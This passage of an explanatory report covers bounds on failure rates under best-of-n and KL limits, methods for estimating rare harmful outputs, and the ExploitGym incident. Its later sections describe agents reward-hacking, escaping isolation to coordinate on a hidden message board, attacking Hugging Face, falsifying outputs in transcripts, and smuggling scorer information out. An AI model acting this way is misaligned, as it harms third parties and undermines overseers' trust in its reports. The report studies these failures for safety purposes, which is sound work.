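| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
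| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk performed best in the largest model, where interactions between tokens probably matter more. But a loss of 1.48 still corresponds to an estimate about 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. More samples improved the recombination method only up to a point, which suggests that its independence assumption was the main source of error.

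Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't rely on search. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. We can't feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but we can estimate the probability as 2^-256 by treating the hash as random. Only an argument like this, based on how a system works, could support a probability as small as 10^-46.

### A follow-up with a different scoring rule

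The Itakura–Saito loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an auditor wouldn't have those probabilities. Their loss is finite at zero, and a parameter α sets how heavily it penalizes an underestimate relative to an overestimate by the same factor. At α = 1.5 the penalties are about equal. At α = 2 the loss is close to Itakura–Saito and penalizes a tenfold underestimate nearly five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate.

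They also adapted multilevel splitting, a technique from physics that breaks a rare event into a series of fairly common ones:

1. Start with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs, and score each by how far the target token is ahead of or behind its strongest rival.
2. Set a threshold that about 40% of the activations pass, discard the others and refill the population with copies of those that passed.
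3. Move the copies around at random, staying above the threshold and following a probability distribution fitted to ordinary activations.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until the target token ranks first, then multiply the fractions that passed.

Fifteen rounds at 40% give 0.4^15, or about one in a million, although no single step involves a rare event.

On the same benchmark with α = 1.5, the splitting method had average losses of 17, 51 and 28 for the three model sizes, compared with 67, 54 and 47 for recombined activations. Both importance sampling methods had losses above 200 because their estimates for the rarest tokens were often zero. With α = 2, recombination did best for every model size, since it tends to overestimate. This bias helps when setting a failure limit, because underestimating p makes a system look safer than it is.

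The reference probabilities are uncertain too. At a probability of 10^-9, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four hits, which gives a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest hits, the splitting method no longer beat recombination for every model size at α = 1.5. Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long per estimate and depends heavily on the fitted distribution. For random hexadecimal inputs, one of twelve estimates was at least a thousand times too low with their usual heavy-tailed distribution, compared with eleven of twelve with a normal distribution.

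### Rare prompts and rare answers

In both of these studies the model is deterministic and the prompt is random, so the probabilities describe how rare certain prompts are. A budget on the searcher instead applies to the model's random choice of answer to a given prompt. For example, two base policies could each fail once in a million times on average. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every prompt, while the second always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. Best-of-1,000 can raise the first policy's failure rate to 0.1%, but it can't change the second's because drawing more answers doesn't change the prompt.

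Over a fixed distribution of prompts, best-of-n fails on average at most n times as often as the base policy, however the failures are distributed across prompts. This average doesn't guarantee a low failure rate on every prompt, because the base policy's failure rate p may be far higher on some prompts than on others. If a KL budget applies only on average, training can use most of it on a few prompts. For example, an average of 1 nat allows 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest.

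In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt. They started with 313 harmful requests and five open models trained to refuse them. With random sampling turned off, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the most cautious model by this measure, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

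To avoid drawing 10,000 answers per prompt, they use importance sampling with an unsafe version of the same model. They create this version by computing the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples and adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes, which makes compliance more likely. To keep the answers close to what the original model would write, they can mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified procedure.

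This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy. With 500 samples it could estimate probabilities near 10^-4, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of containing an event that rare. An estimate of 10^-4 allows best-of-100 on that prompt under the 1% limit.

The method requires access to the model's weights and uses a second language model to classify answers as harmful or not. Angell and colleagues warn that this judge makes mistakes and that a capable misaligned system might produce harm the judge can't detect. Some of their estimates are as low as 10^-12, far too low for their comparison samples of 10,000 answers to confirm.

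### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer can't measure p for every prompt that users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the highest value of p from a small sample of prompts. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the unwanted behavior, and they use extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to predict how the upper tail of these probabilities continues beyond the sample.

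Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^-6 and the top 0.1% of at least 10^-4. The exponent is multiplied by two-thirds, from -6 to -4, when prompts become ten times rarer. The method assumes that this happens again with each further tenfold increase in rarity. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 10^-2.7, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, the method transforms the ten highest values so that they should fall on a straight line, fits the line and extends it. The baseline fits a log-normal distribution to the values for all the prompts, so typical prompts influence its forecast of the extremes.

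The main test used automatically generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, the researchers computed the probability that a Claude model would give one specific harmful answer. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

| Result | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
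|---|---|---|
| Average error in the highest probability | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 orders of magnitude |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some much larger errors raised the average. The researchers also forecast how many requests would exceed a given probability when none in the test sample had done so. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the extreme-value method and 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline.

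Counting only one specific sentence as harmful is a narrow definition of harm. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted any that contained a key term for the substance. The average error for the worst prompt was 0.17 orders of magnitude, which supports using the method for more realistic failures. However, the experiment covered only 10,000 requests, and the probabilities were high enough to estimate from 100 to 500 answers each.

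A forecast of the failure rate on the worst prompt can serve as p in the bound for best-of-n. If the forecast is 1 in 100,000, a developer can allow best-of-1,000 and expect at most 1% failures even on that prompt. If the forecast is 50 times too low, the failure rate could be as high as 39%.

### How an error in p affects each limit

An error in p matters most for the bounds that are otherwise the most useful. If the true p is ten times the estimate, a stated limit of 1% should have been 9.6% for best-of-1,000,000 and 10% under a cap on max divergence. Under a cap on order-2 Rényi divergence, it should have been 3.2%, because that limit is proportional to the square root of p.

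Under a KL budget of 1 nat, the limit would only rise from 1% to 1.02%. Even if p were ten billion times the estimate, the limit would be only 1.3%. The estimate therefore doesn't have to be precise, but a limit near 1% requires an estimate near 10^-46, far below the range in which anyone has tested estimation methods. Reasoning from how the evaluator works could produce such an estimate, but wrongly assuming independence can cause an error of more than ten orders of magnitude. If the 153 features vary together in only twenty independent groups, p is again one in a million, and the limit is 9.5%.

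For best-of-n and caps on the probability ratio, the developer can allow for error by using the upper end of a confidence interval for p. Plain sampling gives a valid interval if the samples are independent, but the newer methods don't guarantee one. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds, because the fitted distribution may not match the real activations.

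### When the inputs change

Any estimate of p applies to the prompts on which the auditor measured it. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 rewrite 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the refusals. The rewrites often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was 9.3 × 10^-7 with the original wording and 0.19 with the most harmful rewrite. At those rates, best-of-1,000 would fail at most 0.1% of the time with the original wording, while best-of-6 could fail 72% of the time with the rewrite.

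This example compares the original with the worst of 25 versions, so it overstates the effect of a typical rewording. Still, an estimate for one wording is poor evidence about another. The argument used for best-of-n also applies to moderate changes in how common each prompt is. If no prompt becomes more than R times as common, the average p rises by at most a factor of R, and the best-of-n limit becomes R·n·p. An adversary who chooses the prompt can make a very rare one certain, so R may be extremely large.

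Jones and colleagues also assume in their forecasts that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. They hope past usage will often be representative, but they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model.

Wu and Hilton suggest measuring p on a distribution that gives at least a tiny probability to every input that might occur after deployment. This might even reveal a model that behaves well only when its input resembles its training data. But it would require estimating very small probabilities. Their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so a uniform distribution over 100-token prompts gives each prompt a probability of about 10^-468. To rule out even one bad prompt, an auditor would have to show that p is below that.

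An agent's inputs can change even if the task doesn't, because its later inputs include files it has written and the results of its commands. An optimized agent may therefore reach situations that the base policy almost never encounters. An auditor can allow for this by measuring p over complete attempts at a task instead of single steps, but that p applies only to the tasks and environments in which the auditor ran the base policy.

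## What security definitions assume that an optimizing agent may not satisfy

A security game assumes that the adversary is trying to win, makes its queries through a stated channel and has its own budget. An AI agent that optimizes a proxy score may differ on all three points. It is trying to get a high score rather than to make the evaluator fail, it can learn about the evaluator from other sources, and it may share what it learns with other agents, so that they benefit from its queries.

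### Seeking a score and seeking a failure

In the twenty-feature example, an adversary trying to cause the failure would return a flawed answer if there were any among the 1,000 samples, and would succeed about once in 1,050 attempts. Best-of-1,000 instead returns the answer with the highest proxy score, so its failure probability also depends on how flawed answers rank on that score.

| Rank of the flawed answers | Failure probability under best-of-1,000 |
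|---|---|
| Below all others | practically zero |
| At the 99th percentile | 1 in 24 million |
| Unrelated to the score | 1 in a million |
| Tied for full marks with 30% of ordinary answers | 1 in 315,000 |
| At the 99.9th percentile | 1 in 2,850 |
| Above all others | 1 in 1,050 |

Ignoring ties, selection makes a failure rarer unless the evaluator ranks it in about the top 0.7%. Selecting hard for a high score therefore removes most ordinary mistakes but makes the few that the evaluator rates very highly more common.

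A developer who doesn't know how flawed answers rank can safely assume that they score highest, because a security guarantee covers every algorithm within the limits, including one that selects for high scores. But this assumption can require much more testing. To keep failures below 1% under best-of-1,000, an auditor who makes it needs about 300,000 failure-free answers, compared with 300 if failures were unrelated to the score.

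The pessimistic assumption is usually closer to the truth for flaws in the evaluator, because an answer can reach the top of the ranking by being overrated. It is less accurate for harms that the evaluator neither rewards nor penalizes.

The two goals can also converge. If an agent has a fixed amount of time, tuning a program to the tests leaves less time to make it correct. The highest-scoring program may then be the worst one, even though the agent wasn't looking for a bad program.

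### Robustness when nobody is malicious

Researchers disagree about whether a safety property must withstand an adversary when nobody is attacking the system. Those who think it must argue that search itself selects for flaws. Many agents have one component that proposes plans and another that rates them. If the rating component overrates some bad plans, a thorough search for the highest-rated plan will tend to pick one of them, even though no part of the agent prefers bad outcomes.

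A related argument concerns the developer's assumptions, such as the belief that no program can pass the tests without solving the task. Optimization pressure doesn't change whether that belief is true. But if it is false, a more capable agent is more likely to discover this, because it is better at working out what is true.

The opposing side replies that if a system optimizes against its own safety measures, its developer has already built it badly. An agent that cares about true quality has no reason to search for plans that would fool its own judgment. People have flawed judgment too, and most manage by avoiding situations that would exploit it. A language model trained only to imitate text doesn't search for high ratings, and it misbehaves mostly when users try to make it misbehave.

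*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, considers a main system and a helper, a second machine-learning system that trains or checks the first. It rates the main system's ability to exploit the helper separately from its incentive to do so. The incentive is high if the helper's score serves as the reward, because training then directly favors exploiting the helper. It is low in imitation training, which rewards a model only for matching its demonstrations.

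These ratings are subjective, and imitation only reaches roughly human performance. One proposal for exceeding that level lets an imitator answer hard questions by sending smaller ones to copies of itself. This system has an incentive to avoid questions that would make the copies fail. But it may also have information about its own weak points, so the essay rates its ability to exploit them as high.

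The essay also argues that helpers will have flaws to find. Researchers trained an opponent for the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the compute that went into KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. Letting KataGo search further ahead made it harder to exploit but did not remove the weakness. The result is good evidence that very capable systems have exploitable flaws. It is weaker evidence that an agent with another goal would find them, because this opponent was trained specifically to beat KataGo.

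Even a helper that plays no part in training, such as an audit tool, can come under some optimization pressure. If a developer uses audit results to decide whether to abort a training run or change its settings, each decision selects for models that do well on the audit. Training ten models and releasing the one with the best audit result is best-of-10 sampling against the audit.

The case against adversarial standards therefore has force when developers avoid selecting outputs by the evaluator's score, and it is a reason to prefer designs that work this way. If developers do select by score, the model's attitude toward its evaluator offers little protection, because best-of-n selection happens outside the model.

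Some current models also appear to do part of the searching themselves. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code while showing awareness that users would not want this. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave models contrasting beliefs about what a grader prefers and measured how far their behavior moved toward the supposed preference. Apollo Research, which ran the study with OpenAI, reports an average shift of 33% for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86% for a version trained to reward-hack. In another comparison, sensitivity to the supposed preference was 24% at an earlier stage of training and 40% at a later one. A model that seeks reward in this way pursues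 what it believes the grader prefers, and that belief may be wrong.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a secret string, the flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 later took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened up to July 13.

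The investigators used a language model to classify the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
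| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In METR's breakdown, about 60% of these agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on solutions and calls the attempt to look them up online a primary driver. METR's breakdown is more detailed, but the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully and say the two motives were often hard to separate. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score.

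Other evidence suggests that the agents were not trying to cause damage. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR describes an agent that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but decided not to. Another agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering.

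These scruples rarely changed what the agents did. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. An adversary seeking to cause harm could have done far more damage with the same access, so a worst-case analysis would have been right about the break-in but overstated the harm.

The incident also exposes a gap in the reply that assuming the worst direction is safe. A worst-case guarantee covers only the failures included in the definition of the failure event. A security game for ExploitGym would probably define winning as passing a task without using the intended weakness. By that definition, the agents gained nothing from attacking Hugging Face, since most of them had already worked out the correct flag from published material. They didn't treat the flag as sufficient because the ExploitGym paper describes a scorer that also checks how an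 agent obtained it. OpenAI's version had no such check, and OpenAI says the extra work didn't improve the evaluation score. The serious harm fell on a third party, outside the winning condition.

The tasks help explain why the agents searched so hard. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If no honest answer can earn full marks on a task, every answer that does is an exploit, so selecting for a high score can only favor exploits. Such a task belongs in the bottom row of the earlier table.

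### Information from outside the stated channel

A query limit assumes that the searcher learns about the evaluator only through its queries. ExploitGym's official channel gave the agent no usable feedback, because a run normally ended when the agent submitted its answer. With zero bits of feedback (k = 0), the bound 2^k·p limits the failure probability to at most p.

The agents learned about the scorer anyway, from the benchmark's paper and public code. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had a universal cheat within four hours. Some agents also arranged for information about the scoring process to reach the board after their own runs had ended. METR counted 351 messages connected with this technique. The first successful ones opened a channel that should not have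 existed, though they revealed little more than that scoring had begun.

Outside information can help or hinder the agent in the twenty-feature example. Suppose a published description of the test suite correctly gives twelve of the twenty features that trigger the flaw. An agent that has read it has a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding on its first attempt, without any query. But if one of the twelve is wrong because the developer has since changed the suite, an agent that trusts the description will never trigger the flaw, however long it searches. Similarly, an inaccurate description of the scorer kept the ExploitGym agents from relying on flags that would have passed.

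An operator can widen the definition to include such sources. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes searchers with only general knowledge of an evaluator, those that can query it, and those that have its weights and code. It advises against relying on secrecy, because attacks have often succeeded without inside knowledge. Published information can also count as advice, as in the definitions that cover precomputation.

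All of this works only for channels the operator knows about. According to OpenAI, one of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant the communication was.

A security game also assumes that the challenger keeps an accurate record. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents falsified the output of some of their own actions. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's technical report says none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. Either way, an operator who counts queries from an agent's transcript should keep a separate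 count that the agent can't access.

### Agents that share their findings

Suppose 1,200 agents face the same test suite, whose score counts how many of the twenty features match. Each agent may submit one test answer and see its score before submitting a final answer. Because the score has 21 possible values, an agent working alone triggers the flaw with probability at most 21/2^20, or about 1 in 50,000. The chance that any of the 1,200 succeeds is at most about 2.4%.

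If the agents post their scores and wait, the first twenty test answers can reveal the whole pattern. All 1,200 final answers can then trigger the flaw, although no agent has made more than one query.

Sharing helps the agents much less when the evaluator reveals only whether the whole pattern matched. The chance that at least one agent succeeds is then about 0.23%, with or without a message board. Communication between agents is therefore most dangerous when each response from the evaluator carries useful information.

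A security definition can handle this by treating all the agents as one adversary with a combined budget of 1,200 queries. But the operator then has to know which agents can communicate. If the operator wrongly assumes they are isolated, they can infer little about what the group can do from a limit on each agent.

Limits on individual agents failed in a similar way at OpenAI, where a cap on one agent's budget did not stop the search it had begun. METR describes an agent that concluded its task was impossible and started the main message board to ask for help. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget introduced itself. The first agent handed over its notes, and the second later coordinated the work of hundreds of others.

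Some agents ran experiments that risked ending their own runs or making their tasks impossible to pass, so that other agents could learn from the results. Such an agent lowers its own expected score while strengthening the group's search, so it doesn't fit the model of a searcher that maximizes its own proxy score. An operator who looked only at individual scores would underestimate the pressure on the evaluator.

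The agents also influenced one another. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the total. The comparison exaggerates the board's influence, since agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for the board. Still, it would be a mistake to treat the 700 attackers as independent failures.

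Pooling 1,200 agents also did not multiply their ability by 1,200. OpenAI reports that the agents got in each other's way and sometimes ignored requests to pause. By July 13, they had not found a general way past the scorer they imagined. METR still concludes that they reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

### What each measure would have recorded

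An evaluation runs a model without changing its parameters. If the base policy is the model under test, the KL divergence at each step was therefore zero throughout the incident, and the agents would have satisfied any KL budget. Their behavior changed because they read messages that no isolated agent would receive. If we instead compare complete runs, including what the agents read, the divergence from isolated runs could be infinite, because some of those messages could never occur in isolation.

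The result might also be very different if the base policy were the model before reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that probing of the surrounding infrastructure and serious cases of unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. But neither OpenAI nor METR reports a KL divergence for that training, so it is unclear from their accounts whether a KL budget would have prevented the change.

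The sample count would have been misleading too. The reports don't say how many runs each task received, but if OpenAI scored each run separately and didn't select the best one, then n = 1 for every run. The total number of runs still matters, because even a rare behavior is likely to occur somewhere in a large experiment. If one isolated agent in 10,000 would start a message board, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 would. Independent sampling would limit the damage to that one run, but here a single message could affect hundreds of others.

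A count of official evaluator queries would have shown at most one per run, and probably none for the many agents that suddenly stopped early on July 12, since METR believes an outside process ended their runs before they could submit. The investigators did not look closely at the remaining agents' final submissions, so their report doesn't establish how many false passes the search produced.

The number of feedback bits is no easier to reconstruct. The official channel returned none that an agent could use. The message board had an enormous capacity, but most of what the agents posted there came from their own experiments or from public sources, not from the scorer, so its capacity would greatly overstate how much feedback they received. The reports contain no better estimate.

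Computation is the measure with the clearest link to the behavior. OpenAI gave its agents different amounts of reasoning and found that those with more were more likely to take part in the message board. This may be partly because finding the board takes time, and OpenAI doesn't say whether agents with large and small budgets had the same mix of tasks. The reports also don't give enough information to calculate the total computation used in the incident. METR says that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, but OpenAI redacted the agents' budgets, and the reports omit the model's size, which is needed to convert tokens to operations.

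The base failure probability, p, is also missing. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI reports that running the model with ChatGPT's production software and instructions can reduce this rate by a factor of more than 100, but it doesn't give the rate in either setting. An auditor who measured p in the production setting and applied it to the research setting could underestimate it by that factor, even for agents that never communicate.
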